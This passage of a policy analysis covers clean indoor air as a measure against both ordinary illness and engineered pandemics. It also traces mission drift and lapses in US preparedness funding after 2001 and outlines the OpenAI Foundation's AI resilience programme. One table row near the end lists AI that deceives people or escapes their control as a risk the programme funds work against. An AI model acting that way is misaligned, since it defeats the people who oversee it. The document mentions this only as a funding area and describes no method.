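None of these studies measured support for spending on resilience. A direct test would describe the same classroom filters at the same cost to everyone and vary only the reason given for buying them. One group would read about sick days, another about the next natural pandemic and a third about engineered pathogens. A fourth would read about both sick days and engineered pathogens, since an advocate can give both reasons. If the fourth group were as supportive as the first, an advocate whose main concern is engineered pathogens could say so without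 losing votes. Researchers should also ask whether people would pay extra for a filter strong enough for a pandemic.

If about half the public supports the purchase, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would take roughly 1,570 people per group, or about 6,300 in total. The researchers would also need to survey school officials and hospital managers, who make many of these purchases. They have budgets to balance and may be unaffected by the anger that brings voters to a protest over a data centre.

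## Cleaner indoor air as a measure with two purposes

Air filters that a school buys to reduce sick days may also protect against an engineered virus, depending on how infectious the virus is, how much air the filters clean and whether anyone keeps them running. Cleaner indoor air is a good test of whether one design can serve both purposes, because engineers can calculate its effect and researchers have tried the equipment in schools and care homes.

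### Three ways to clean the air

People with an airborne infection breathe out tiny particles that carry the pathogen and can float in a closed room for hours. Ventilation dilutes them with outdoor air. Opening windows can work very well. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of eight hospitals in which open windows and doors gave a median of 28 air changes per hour, more than twice the 12 that mechanical systems normally supply in high-risk hospital areas. But people shut windows against cold, noise and smoke, and it costs a lot to heat or cool that much outdoor air.

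Filtration draws air through a dense material that traps the particles. A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter catches 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, the size that gets through most easily. The cleaned air then mixes with unfiltered air, so a room takes time to clear. In one laboratory test, one air change removed 85% of coronavirus particles, and seven removed 99.97%.

Germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates airborne pathogens but doesn't remove the particles that carry them. Conventional lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so installers put them inside air ducts or aim them above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet (far-UVC) lamps, which usually have a wavelength of 222 nanometres, seem safe enough to shine on people directly, though their long-term safety is still uncertain. Columbia University's *New Type of Ultraviolet Light Makes Indoor Air as Safe as Outdoors* describes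 a test in which the lamps cut airborne microbes by more than 98% in under five minutes. Ultraviolet light can also set off reactions that produce ozone and fine particles. In *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in a small conference room.

Engineers compare all three methods in equivalent air changes per hour. A lamp that provides ten lowers the concentration of live pathogen as much as ten roomfuls of clean air per hour would. *Exploring Far-UVC*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts one of the most promising far-UVC results at 184. US health authorities recommend at least five for ordinary rooms, and hospital operating theatres need about 20.

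### How much clean air each purpose needs

The Wells-Riley equation, which came out of a study of a measles outbreak, estimates a person's risk of catching an airborne infection in a shared room:

P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt/Q)

- P is the probability that a susceptible person becomes infected.
- I is the number of infectious people in the room.
- q is the rate at which each of them gives off infectious doses, in quanta per hour.
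- p is the susceptible person's breathing rate, in cubic metres per hour.
- t is the time they spend in the room, in hours.
- Q is the supply of clean air, in cubic metres per hour. It can include the equivalent airflow from filters and lamps.

*COVID-19 Contagion Risk Estimation Model for Indoor Environments* defines a quantum as the dose that infects 63% of susceptible people. Iqpt/Q is the average number of quanta a person inhales. An engineered pathogen could raise q by making infected people shed more of it or by infecting others at a smaller dose, and Lerner and colleagues expect at least one of these.

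If Iqpt/Q is 0.1, the infection risk is 9.5%. Tripling the clean airflow divides the exponent by three and cuts the risk to 3.3%. If Iqpt/Q is 3, the risk is 95%, and tripling the airflow lowers it only to 63%. Lowering it to 9.5% takes thirty times the original airflow.

Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025) studied classrooms in the north-eastern United States in *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*. The rooms had a median volume of 247 cubic metres and 3.3 air changes per hour. If one infectious child spends six hours in such a room with classmates who each breathe half a cubic metre of air per hour, the milder case corresponds to about 27 quanta per hour and the severe one to about 815. *Case Study of Airborne Pathogen Dispersion Patterns in Emergency Departments* cites a range of 15 to 500 quanta per hour for influenza.

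| Clean airflow | Air changes per hour | Risk in the milder case | Risk in the severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 3 times | 10 | 3.3% | 63% |
| 10 times | 33 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 30 times | 99 | 0.3% | 9.5% |

The classrooms in Sun and colleagues' study each had four portable purifiers, which nearly doubled the clean airflow. Tripling the original airflow would take about nine purifiers, and multiplying it by thirty would take about 130. No school could fit 130 purifiers in a classroom, but far-UVC lamps might deliver that much equivalent airflow if they work as well in classrooms as in the best tests. People who worry about engineered pathogens therefore have a reason to prefer the lamps, one that a school trying to reduce sick days doesn't share.

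Ordinary filters would still help in the severe case, where tripling the airflow prevents about 32 infections per 100 people over a single day, compared with six in the milder case. But the risk rises with each further day of exposure. After five days with an infectious classmate, the risk with tripled airflow is 15% in the milder case and over 99% in the severe one. In the severe case, the filters therefore mainly delay infection, which is useful if somebody notices the outbreak and closes the school in the meantime.

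The same problem appears across a whole population. Kleinwaks and colleagues estimate a 68% cut in the transmission of a measles-like pathogen, which they describe as about a third of the effort needed to prevent such a pandemic. If each case would otherwise infect 15 people, it would still infect nearly five after the cut, and the outbreak would keep growing. The same cut would easily stop a winter flu in which each case infects one or two others.

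These calculations depend on strong assumptions. As *Preventing Airborne Disease Transmission* explains, the basic equation assumes that the room's air is perfectly mixed and the concentration of pathogen is steady, and it has no separate term for pathogens dying off in the air. Because it assumes perfect mixing, it underestimates the danger to someone talking face to face with an infectious person. The assumption of a steady concentration poorly describes places people visit briefly, such as the nail salons in *An estimation of airborne SARS-CoV-2 infection transmission risk*. The equation also leaves out infection by touch and treats everyone as equally susceptible.

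### What each purpose would buy

A buyer who wants cleaner air to reduce ordinary illness would start with schools, where absences disrupt teaching and can cost money, and care homes, where infections can kill. Preparing for a catastrophe means slowing an outbreak before anyone has noticed it and keeping essential services running once it is under way, and these two jobs call for different purchases.

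An engineered pathogen might spread before people have symptoms, so slowing an unnoticed outbreak requires equipment that runs every day in many buildings. Lerner and colleagues recommend in-room air cleaners and upper-room ultraviolet light wherever most occupants regularly spend more than a small part of their day. These places include the schools and care homes that the everyday buyer would choose anyway.

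They also list five ways such equipment has to do better than measures people adopt only during a natural outbreak. It must remove pathogens faster, cost less to run, be safe and comfortable over years of exposure, stay acceptable to the public and keep working when poorly maintained. A head teacher would want the last four too, so the two purposes conflict mainly over how much air to clean.

Protecting essential services means covering different buildings, such as hospitals, power stations, waterworks and food warehouses, which figures on school absence would not identify. Staff there would also need much more protection than tripled airflow provides, and a respirator is probably the cheapest way to get it. If it removes 90% of the pathogen its wearer would otherwise inhale, it has the same effect in the equation as ten times the airflow. In the severe case it reduces the risk from 95% to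 26%, and adding tripled airflow reduces it to 9.5%. Respirators also help at close range, where cleaning the room's air helps least. Schools have little reason to buy them for ordinary winters, so a programme justified by better attendance would leave them out. Someone also has to store and replace them, which has caused trouble for national mask stockpiles.

Unlike the designs in the earlier selection model, a single purifier can run quietly every day and keep extra power in reserve. *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control* (Julin, Elgersma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian pilot that ran portable purifiers at level four of eight to keep the noise acceptable. A school could turn such machines up in an emergency, when people would probably tolerate more noise for a while. This wouldn't increase the airflow thirtyfold, but it is a small concession for an advocate to ask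 for.

### How daily use helps in a catastrophe

Regular sales give manufacturers a reason to keep factories and trained installers, and expanding an existing production line is quicker than starting one during a pandemic. But the market for far-UVC has trouble getting started. *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), a Works in Progress article by Blueprint Biosecurity, argues that cautious public institutions want more evidence than any profit-making company can afford to collect. A charity or government could bring in ordinary customers by paying for the trials, and those customers' orders would build capacity for an emergency.

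Years of use in hospitals and offices could also reveal effects on skin, eyes and indoor air that short experiments miss, if someone records them. But *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped*, a Founders Pledge post, argues that slightly faster adoption isn't worth a loss of safety or public trust, partly because catastrophic biological risks are relatively rare. The post also leaves open whether far-UVC is better value than conventional germicidal lamps in many settings. A commenter who had worked on a report for the health non-profit 1Day Sooner and the research group Rethink Priorities replied that funders may still have reasons to concentrate on far-UVC, but did not dismiss the older lamps.

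Daily use can also keep equipment in working order. In an English trial, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) found that bedroom purifiers ran on a median of 97% of days (*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*). A purifier kept in a storeroom may need a new filter just when many other people need one. But Lerner and colleagues warn that people lose the motivation to maintain equipment when a threat is no longer on their minds. A visible benefit in ordinary years, if there is one, would help sustain that motivation.

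### What trials show about ordinary illness

Hay and colleagues found no clear benefit from putting HEPA purifiers in the bedrooms and communal rooms of randomly chosen care homes for one winter. Neither infections among residents nor sickness absence among staff fell significantly. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) switched ultraviolet units on and off in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of Australian care homes and found a similar result.

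*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in Denmark, but the study did not assign homes at random. Sun and colleagues measured viruses in the air in schools. *Air cleaners and respiratory infections in schools* reports on a study that followed 38 Swiss pupils. In the table, a ratio below 1 favours the equipment.

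| Equipment and place | Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| HEPA purifiers, 91 English care homes | Respiratory infections | 0.92 (0.64–1.33) |
| Germicidal ultraviolet, four Australian care homes | Respiratory infections | 0.91 (0.77–1.09) |
| Far-UVC in common rooms, one Danish care home | Infections treated in hospital | 0.12 (0.04–0.34) |
| Far-UVC in common rooms and bedrooms, another Danish home | Infections treated in hospital | 0.69 (0.23–2.07) |
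| HEPA purifiers, 200 American classrooms | Odds of high virus levels in the air | 0.50 (0.08–3.25) |
| HEPA purifiers, two Swiss classes | Risk of infection | 0.73 (0.44–1.18) |

Most of these intervals are wide enough to include both a useful benefit and none. The English trial's results, for example, are consistent with a 25% fall in infections. The Australian researchers also found 12.2% fewer infections per week in a second analysis, but they added that analysis because the trial ran much longer than planned. The Danish figure of 0.12 is hard to believe because the home with lamps in more rooms did worse, the infections included urinary ones that cleaner air would be unlikely to prevent, and one of the listed affiliations is the company that made the lamps.

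Julin and colleagues point out that the fall in absences in the Milan trial is significant only at the 10% level, and that a completed British trial had not yet published its findings. A better test of ultraviolet light ran in 12 French nursing homes until April 2026. According to its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, some of the 848 devices contained a hidden filter that blocked the light, so staff couldn't tell which were working.

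The equipment may have cleaned too little air, which could explain the weak results. The English bedroom purifiers ran on their quietest setting, cleaning 60 cubic metres per hour, because residents had to live with the noise and the draught. Hay and colleagues doubt that residents would have accepted more. If so, the airflow that people find comfortable on ordinary days is too low even for ordinary infections, and far too low for a severe pandemic.

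It is also possible that residents caught most of their infections by touch or at close range. If the Australian units doubled the clean airflow and so halved the risk from shared air in the rooms they covered, a 9% fall in all infections would mean that only about 18% had spread that way. An engineered pathogen that spread mainly through the air would behave differently, so these trials are weak evidence against clean air as protection from a catastrophe, but stronger evidence against promising a care home fewer winter infections. Hay and colleagues put the cost of 15 purifiers at £10,275 per home over five years and find too little evidence to support the purchase. That leaves advocates without an argument unless they have also mentioned pandemics.

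Filters have a surer everyday benefit, which is that they remove smoke and dust. *Classroom air quality in a randomized crossover trial* (Simona, Bartell and Vieira, 2025) found that Los Angeles classrooms with HEPA air cleaners had 39.9% less fine-particle pollution than classrooms whose cleaners had weaker filters. The best-supported everyday argument therefore gives schools a reason to buy filters rather than ultraviolet lamps, which leave smoke and dust in the air but might cope with the severe case.

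### How advocates present clean air

Blueprint Biosecurity (2025) is open about its main concern, calling itself "a pandemic prevention nonprofit" on its social media profile. When it released its far-UVC report in March 2025, it described the technology as promising for "combatting airborne disease", a phrase that covers winter flu as well as an engineered virus. The summary of *Blueprint for Far-UVC* (Blueprint Biosecurity, 2025) also refers to airborne infection control, and it lists real-world effectiveness among the things researchers still need to establish, which is a fair description of the evidence given the trial results.

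Writers who took up the report adapted it to their readers. *Exploring Far-UVC* sorts its case into promise, neglect and tractability, which resemble the three tests effective altruists use to choose causes. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025), a commentary in a biodefence newsletter, introduces Blueprint as a pandemic-prevention group but concludes with far-UVC's value for infection control in healthcare. These pitches reorder the reasons for far-UVC but are still open about the pandemic one.

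The American Lung Association (2026) makes a different argument to state officials in the United States. It leads with asthma, absenteeism and learning, and adds that healthier schools can also save energy. Lung health is the association's own goal, so this isn't co-benefit framing. The association could still be a useful ally for people worried about pandemics, because it asks states for ventilation standards. But its report also covers radon, mould and pest control, and a state could spend heavily on those without slowing the spread of a virus.

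## What happened to earlier preparedness money

The choice between spending on viruses and on radon resembles ones American governments have faced before. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, Congress paid for stronger health departments, safer cities, a larger stockpile of medical supplies and a reserve fund for vaccines and drugs. Auditors and congressional researchers have since traced much of that money.

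None of these programmes is a pure example of co-benefit framing. In 2002 catastrophe was the popular argument for funding, so a sheriff who wanted a vehicle for everyday use had good reason to cite terrorism in the request. Their later history is still relevant because people with ordinary problems ended up controlling budgets that Congress had approved for rare events.

### What would count as drift

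Calling a change mission drift requires a written purpose from the time of the grant, and evidence that funding continued but was spent on things less useful for that purpose. Three other outcomes are easy to mistake for drift.

| Outcome | What the accounts show | Example with school air filters |
|---|---|---|
| Mission drift | The budget continues, but purchases serve the original purpose less well | The state buys radon fans instead |
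| Lapse | The whole budget shrinks or ends | The state stops replacing the filters |
| Displacement | Catastrophe spending takes staff or money from ordinary services | School nurses miss their rounds to rehearse for an outbreak |
| Justified change | Purchases change because the threat has changed | The state buys ultraviolet lamps because a new virus is too infectious for filters |

Ring-fencing, a legal restriction on what a fund may buy, can prevent drift but not a lapse, because a legislature can still leave the fund empty. Displacement harms the advocate's partners, who joined for the everyday benefits. A justified change needs no remedy, but an official who wants to spend the money on something else will usually claim that the threat has changed.

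Whether spending counts as mission drift also depends on whose purpose is used to judge it. If a law lets a fund prepare for both terrorism and hurricanes, spending on hurricanes is consistent with the law, but an advocate who supported it only because of terrorism would still see drift. Government accounts also record dollars rather than the value of protection against extreme events, so they can only suggest what share of that protection survived.

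### Health departments after the anthrax letters

Anthrax spores sent through the US mail in autumn 2001 caused 22 cases and five deaths, according to *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002). *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19* describes how, until then, separate teams had dealt with outbreaks, toxic exposures and hurricanes, and bioterrorism had been a minor political concern. Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 almost unanimously, and the federal government gave states and hospitals roughly $1 billion that year for laboratories, disease surveillance, staff and emergency plans.

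Supporters said the money would strengthen ordinary services too. A laboratory that can identify anthrax can also identify food poisoning, and an investigator hired in case of smallpox can trace measles.

In 2004, Hillel Cohen, Robert Gould and Victor Sidel argued in the *American Journal of Public Health* that bioterrorism preparedness had wasted public health resources and had caused illness and death without evidence of benefit. One of their two main examples was the smallpox vaccination campaign that President George W. Bush announced in December 2002. Officials had hoped to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in the first stage, but fewer than 40,000 volunteered. Some of these volunteers became seriously ill, and several died. Cohen, Gould and Sidel saw no clear evidence that Americans had ever faced a threat of exposure to smallpox.

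They complained of displacement, the opposite of mission drift. They thought the money had been tied too closely to catastrophes, at the expense of everyday health. A coalition can therefore fail its members by neglecting either goal, and a health officer who remembers 2003 may be wary of the next advocate who promises that pandemic money will help with measles. But the three opposed biodefence in general, and also feared that more laboratories handling dangerous pathogens would make a release more likely. Their article is a critique of the policy, and it doesn't audit the grants or measure how much ordinary work health departments gave up.

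Congressional Research Service's *Public Health and Medical Preparedness and Response* (2009) attributes Congress's increased interest in preparedness to Hurricane Katrina and fears of an influenza pandemic, as well as the 2001 attacks. A health department that moved from planning for anthrax to planning for influenza was probably responding to a real change in the evidence, since bird flu was killing people in Asia and there had been no more anthrax letters.

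During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worked with states and localities to distribute vaccine and supplies. *Influenza Pandemic* (2011), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites an estimate of up to 89 million American cases and reports that over $6 billion was available for the response. That is several times what states received in regular grants in a typical year, so those grants had at most built a system for distributing emergency money.

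After that, the larger problem was that federal preparedness grants to the states shrank. By the end of 2011, Security Magazine's *Report Says U.S. Disaster Readiness at Risk* (2011) had covered a warning that linked the country's readiness for outbreaks, natural disasters and bioterrorism to the federal budget.

### Grants to cities at risk of terrorism

The stated purpose of the Urban Area Security Initiative, which the Department of Homeland Security has run since 2003, is narrower. Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group, reports that the department describes the grants as helping "high-threat, high-density urban areas" prevent, withstand and recover from terrorism. The grants totaled more than $660 million in 2011.

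In 2007, an act to carry out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations allowed recipients of preparedness money to prepare for disasters unrelated to terrorism, as long as the same spending also helped build their capability against terrorism. A co-benefit could therefore legally justify a purchase. This makes sense for a generator that would keep a hospital open after a bombing or a flood. But a police chief could make a similar argument for almost any vehicle, so the federal government had to judge which arguments were good.

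Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma known for attacking wasteful spending, thought it was judging badly. In December 2012 he published *Safety at Any Price*, which found that the programme had received $7.1 billion since 2003 and was struggling to demonstrate that it made cities safer. The Washington Times (2012) listed some of the purchases he had found:

- 13 sno-cone machines in Michigan
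- a $98,000 underwater robot in Columbus, Ohio
- an armoured vehicle for a tiny New Hampshire town, which used it to patrol the annual pumpkin festival

Cook County, which includes Chicago, had a larger failure with Project Shield, a program that received $45 million of the grants. The department's inspector general found that federal officials had not made sure Illinois was monitoring the spending. A new county board president ended the program after seven troubled years.

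Coburn's examples don't show how much of the money drifted from its purpose. The $45 million is about 0.6% of $7.1 billion, and the robot adds almost nothing to that share. Coburn was looking for waste, so he had no reason to describe ordinary purchases that worked as intended. Some of his examples may not be drift either. Project Shield seems to have been a badly managed attempt at the stated purpose.

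Recipients defended some of the spending. The most ridiculed item was a "zombie apocalypse" demonstration at a resort near San Diego. The columnist Gene Healy quotes a spokesman who called it "a very real exercise" and denied that it was a costume party. He could be right, since an exercise can use a silly story to practise a serious response. A report defending the programme said that 67% of the urban areas receiving grants used them for critical infrastructure. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, objected that the report did not measure what the spending had achieved. The objection is fair, because a city that spent only a little of its grant on its water supply could still be counted in the 67%.

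A better reply came after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. The city's police commissioner, Edward Davis, told Congress that federally funded training and exercises had helped the emergency services respond. He had an interest in keeping the grants, but he was describing an actual attack. The bombing killed three people at the scene, though, so it provides little evidence of how a city would cope with thousands of casualties.

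Nobody can calculate the share kept, because the department never measured what the grants built. The Daily Signal cites a 2009 GAO finding that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which administers the grants, had no way to assess how cities' joint efforts had improved their preparedness. Coburn said the same of all the department's grant programmes, which had distributed $35 billion since 2003, according to FEDweek.

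*Of Risk and Pork*, Lakoff and Klinenberg's peer-reviewed study of the controversy over the grants, describes how think-tank experts, journalists, politicians and officials fought over what counted as a legitimate risk assessment. Enterprising city and regional officials used different techniques to identify local risks. A recipient that can choose the method can move money towards its own priorities while appearing to keep to the purpose of the grant.

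The programme also partly lapsed. Ben Friedman wrote in late 2011 that Buffalo, Syracuse, Rochester and Albany had lost their grants, and that a new spending bill would cut state and local grants by about $1 billion. The remaining $959 million had to cover at least nine programmes, including port security and emergency medical response. These cuts would have reduced both useful and useless purchases, so an advocate shouldn't count them as drift.

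### The respirators that nobody replaced

President Bill Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and pushed for a stockpile of medicines for civilians. Congress at first gave the stockpile about $51 million a year. After 2001 its budget grew roughly tenfold, and under a new law its purpose was to protect Americans "in the event of a bioterrorist attack or other public health emergency".

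*The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General, describes how the stockpile's responsibilities grew. The stockpile took on antiviral drugs for influenza in 2003, mobile medical stations in 2004, hurricane relief in 2005, the response to a pandemic in 2009 and protective equipment for Ebola in 2014, but its regular budget did not grow to match.

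Most of the respirators came from separate emergency funds. In 2006 Congress paid for 104 million N95s to prepare for an influenza pandemic, according to a Bloomberg News report quoted by The Daily Wire. N95s are close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95% of airborne particles. When an influenza pandemic arrived in 2009, the stockpile sent out 85 million of them, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*.

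Manufacturers, who stood to profit from the sale, urged the government to restock masks immediately. The Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked* reports that a federally backed task force also recommended replacing the roughly 100 million masks used. The government did not replace them before COVID-19.

Figures in Kuiken and Gottron (2023), *The Strategic National Stockpile*, a report for Congress, show that the stockpile's regular budget fell from $596 million in 2010 to $478 million in 2013, a cut of 24% after inflation. The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020) reports officials' explanation that life-saving drugs and equipment were more urgent. The stockpile's former director told senators in 2020 that, without extra money, the government's advisers on purchases had recommended leaving products such as masks to the commercial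 market and concentrating the stockpile on things that nobody could buy quickly in an emergency.

This reasoning was sound as long as the market worked. But hospitals stocked as few masks as they could, manufacturers did the same with raw materials, and many factories were abroad. In August 2019, Crimson Contagion, a federal influenza pandemic exercise, showed that foreign suppliers could not meet American demand and that other countries would keep masks for their own people. HHS circulated the findings in January 2020, the month the first American COVID-19 cases were reported. The advisory group that should have reviewed the stockpile's contents had not met since 2017, so managers were still relying on a 2016 review.

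Between 11 and 24 March 2020, the stockpile shipped 90% of the supplies it had for a pandemic. The nationwide distribution included about 12 million N95s, a seventh of the 2009 total. Fortune (2020) reported that by early April HHS was sending out the rest, apart from a reserve for federal staff. Meanwhile, hospitals bought protective equipment from paint shops and beauty salons.

Restocking the stockpile to its earlier level would have helped, but according to Kuiken and Gottron, demand would probably still have exceeded supply, because planners had never meant it to last through a long nationwide emergency. HHS then rebuilt it in a hurry. HHS's *Building a More Resilient Strategic National Stockpile* reports that by October 2020 the stockpile held eight times as many N95s as before the pandemic, as part of a programme that drew on $8.8 billion of emergency money for equipment and medicines.

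By the test above, the loss of the respirators was mainly a lapse. Congress bought them once, the country used most of them in a pandemic, and no regular budget paid for more. Priorities also changed, but towards rarer threats. Kuiken and Gottron note that between 2015 and 2021, three-quarters of HHS's spending on medical supplies for the stockpile, excluding COVID-19, went to smallpox and anthrax. They describe this as a preference for preparing for unlikely bioterrorist attacks with severe consequences.

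Whether that preference protected people from an extreme catastrophe depends on which catastrophe one fears. The stockpile had enough smallpox vaccine for a nationwide campaign, which would be invaluable in a smallpox attack but useless against an unfamiliar engineered virus. Respirators work against almost anything airborne. Advocates worried about a new pathogen therefore lost protection because money went to preparing for other catastrophes. The usual warnings about mission drift don't cover this risk, because they concern drift towards everyday needs.

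### Project BioShield and its legal limits

After 2001, drug companies told Congress that they could not make money from treatments for diseases that hardly anyone caught. In 2004 Congress set up Project BioShield, which let HHS promise to buy a product up to eight years (later ten) before it was ready. HHS would pay the companies mainly on delivery. *The Project BioShield Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the purchases drew on $5.593 billion that Congress had provided in advance for 2004 to 2013.

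HHS could use this fund only for products against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents that the Department of Homeland Security had formally found to be "a material threat" to the population. The list included anthrax, smallpox, Ebola, plague and nerve agents, but not influenza. HHS spent about $1.45 billion on anthrax, $1.1 billion on smallpox, $476 million on botulism and the rest on radiation and nerve agents.

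Congress kept the power to take the preparedness money back and had transferred 41% of it by 2013. The Congressional Research Service lists each transfer, so the money can be traced.

| Use of the original fund | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying products against listed threats | About $3.3 billion | 59% |
| Developing such products to the point where HHS could buy them | $1.825 billion | 33% |
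| Basic research on biodefence and emerging infections | $304 million | 5% |
| Preparing for and responding to pandemic influenza | $137 million | 2% |
| Cancelled | $25 million | Under 1% |

If only purchases of finished products count, 59% of the fund's money stayed with the original threats. Most of the money Congress moved out of the fund went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an agency within HHS that pays companies to develop such products. If that money counts too, the share is about 92%.

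Congress moved money to BARDA because companies needed help earlier, while their products were still likely to fail. HHS had awarded its first BioShield contract, worth $879 million, to VaxGen for a new anthrax vaccine, and cancelled it two years later when VaxGen missed a deadline. Payment on delivery limited the government's loss to about $2 million, but it left the country without the vaccine. Moving the money therefore looks more like a justified change than drift.

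The unspent money also attracted people with unrelated plans. HHS was spending about $330 million a year from a fund sized for $560 million a year. Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2010) reported that a 2010 bill for disaster relief and summer jobs would have taken back up to $2 billion, over a third of the original fund. The later list of cancellations and transfers includes no such cut, so the proposal evidently failed. The fund survived because lawmakers chose not to take the money, and the ring-fence could not have stopped them from taking it.

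BARDA's own budget had weaker protection. *HHS Misused Millions of Dollars Intended for Vaccine Research, Emergency Preparedness* (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2021) summarises an investigation by the HHS inspector general that followed a whistleblower complaint. Officials in the office above BARDA had used BARDA's research money to remove furniture, subscribe to news services and pay people who worked elsewhere, so often that staff spoke of the "Bank of BARDA". In the 2019 budget year, about $25 million improperly left the research programmes. Reports to Congress for 2007 to 2016 failed to account for $517.8 million in administrative spending.

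This is the clearest example of drift in the four cases, and administrators caused it rather than hospitals or police forces. The investigation did not total the misused money, and it concerned BARDA's research money, not the BioShield reserve. But between 2009 and 2013, BARDA's money for work on these threats came out of that reserve. Even if all $517.8 million had come from BioShield and gone to other purposes, about 82% of the original fund would have remained for work on the listed threats.

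In 2013, Congress loosened the limits with a law that let the health secretary redirect up to $1.4 billion of the next five years' BioShield money to BARDA without a congressional vote. Congress provided about $2.2 billion over those years, by Kuiken and Gottron's figures, so the secretary could have moved more than 60% of it. Congress also began to fund BioShield year by year. That leaves less idle money for others to take, but companies said they needed a longer commitment to attract investors.

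Ring-fencing thus controlled what HHS could buy from the fund. It didn't bind Congress, and once money had moved to BARDA, it didn't stop administrators from misusing BARDA's budget. It also added to the national stockpile's costs, because the stockpile had to store products bought through BioShield and often replace them when they expired. In December 2019 HHS projected that smallpox and anthrax supplies alone would cost $1.04 billion in 2022, more than the $845 million that Congress gave the whole stockpile that year. BioShield could cover some of that cost, but the pressure on the stockpile's budget helps explain why masks came last.

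COVID-19 exposed another weakness in the list of threats. A fund restricted to named agents spends its money on those agents, but the danger in 2020 was a virus nobody had named. The more flexible parts of the system proved more useful. BARDA managed many of the federal contracts for COVID-19 vaccines, and those vaccines first reached the public under an emergency power created by the BioShield Act. Advocates who fear an engineered pathogen would do better to restrict a fund by function, such as protection against any airborne virus, than by a list of known diseases.

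### What the cases have in common

In all four cases, Congress funded preparedness more readily after a frightening event than in the quiet years that followed. It paid for respirators during a bird flu scare, but the 2009 pandemic used up most of them and nobody replaced them until COVID-19 arrived. Funding lapses did at least as much damage as mission drift, so advocates who win funding for a purchase also need a budget to maintain it.

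Officials also had poor measures of what the money was buying. FEMA could not assess what cities had gained, the stockpile went years without a review, and Congress received incomplete accounts of BARDA's spending. Without better measures, a programme can drift for years before anyone notices, and officials can't prove that it has kept its purpose when it has.

Everyday sales of masks gave the government a reason not to stockpile any. This complicates co-benefit framing, because people who want cleaner air hope that everyday sales will keep factories ready for an emergency. An ordinary market can help in a catastrophe only if somebody checks that it could expand quickly and that its factories would still deliver.

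These cases cannot show how often drift happens. Researchers and journalists know about them partly because something went wrong, while a programme that kept to its purpose would attract few audits. All four come from one country and the same wave of fear after 2001. They also aren't independent, since BioShield's purchases filled the stockpile and strained the stockpile's budget. Even if the four programmes were independent and randomly chosen, drift in two of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

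A usable estimate of drift would require researchers to list every preparedness programme that Congress funded in a given period, without looking at how each one turned out. They would then record each programme's stated purpose, follow its spending for ten or fifteen years and apply the same test for drift to all of them.

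## Where AI resilience funds and institutions have put their effort

Measuring drift in a new programme requires knowing its original purpose and who received the money. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of the AI company OpenAI, has explained the purpose of its AI Resilience programme, but by November 2026 it did not seem to have published a list of grants. OpenAI has named the 14 recipients of a much smaller set of grants, so those can be categorised. Governments have also changed the remits of institutions they created to deal with AI risk, though not all in the same direction.

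### What the OpenAI Foundation says it will fund

The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience in October 2025 and chose Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, to lead the resilience work (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). It announced its first resilience grants on 1 June 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026). Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was still finalising the grants at the time, that they were worth over $130 million, and that they were "to be shared publicly soon".

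Zaremba uses "resilience" more broadly, to include making AI models themselves safer. He chose four areas that combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". Three of them cover both severe scenarios and ordinary problems.

| Area | Severe scenarios | Ordinary problems |
|---|---|---|
| Biological resilience | Engineered pandemics | Natural outbreaks |
| Cyber resilience | Attacks on critical systems, and new threats from artificial general intelligence | Weak defences at organisations with little money |
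| Model safety | AI that deceives people or escapes their control | Untruthful or unreliable answers |
| Young people | None stated | Effects on learning, development and relationships |

The selection criterion's two aims, reducing large risks and showing immediate impact, could conflict. A large risk can be a catastrophic one, but a programme officer who has to show immediate impact can't wait for a catastrophe to prove that a grant worked. She could instead count respirators delivered or software flaws repaired. The criterion would also let her fund whatever does the most good this year, but it would probably exclude refuges.

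In biology, Zaremba gives priority to "pathogen-agnostic" defences, which don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. This avoids the weakness of Project BioShield's list of named threats. Two of his examples, protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, fit the description well. He also lists medical countermeasures, but most vaccines and drugs work against only one pathogen or a few related ones, so a grant for a quickly adaptable vaccine method would fit his aim better than one for another anthrax vaccine.

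Zaremba explains the programme by comparing AI with fire and electricity. Fire burned down cities until people developed hydrants, fire brigades, building codes and materials that don't burn easily. After Edison's power station lit up part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated giving it up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national electrical code made it safe enough for a child to use. He thinks the critical difference with AI is speed, since societies took millennia to learn to live with fire and decades with electricity.

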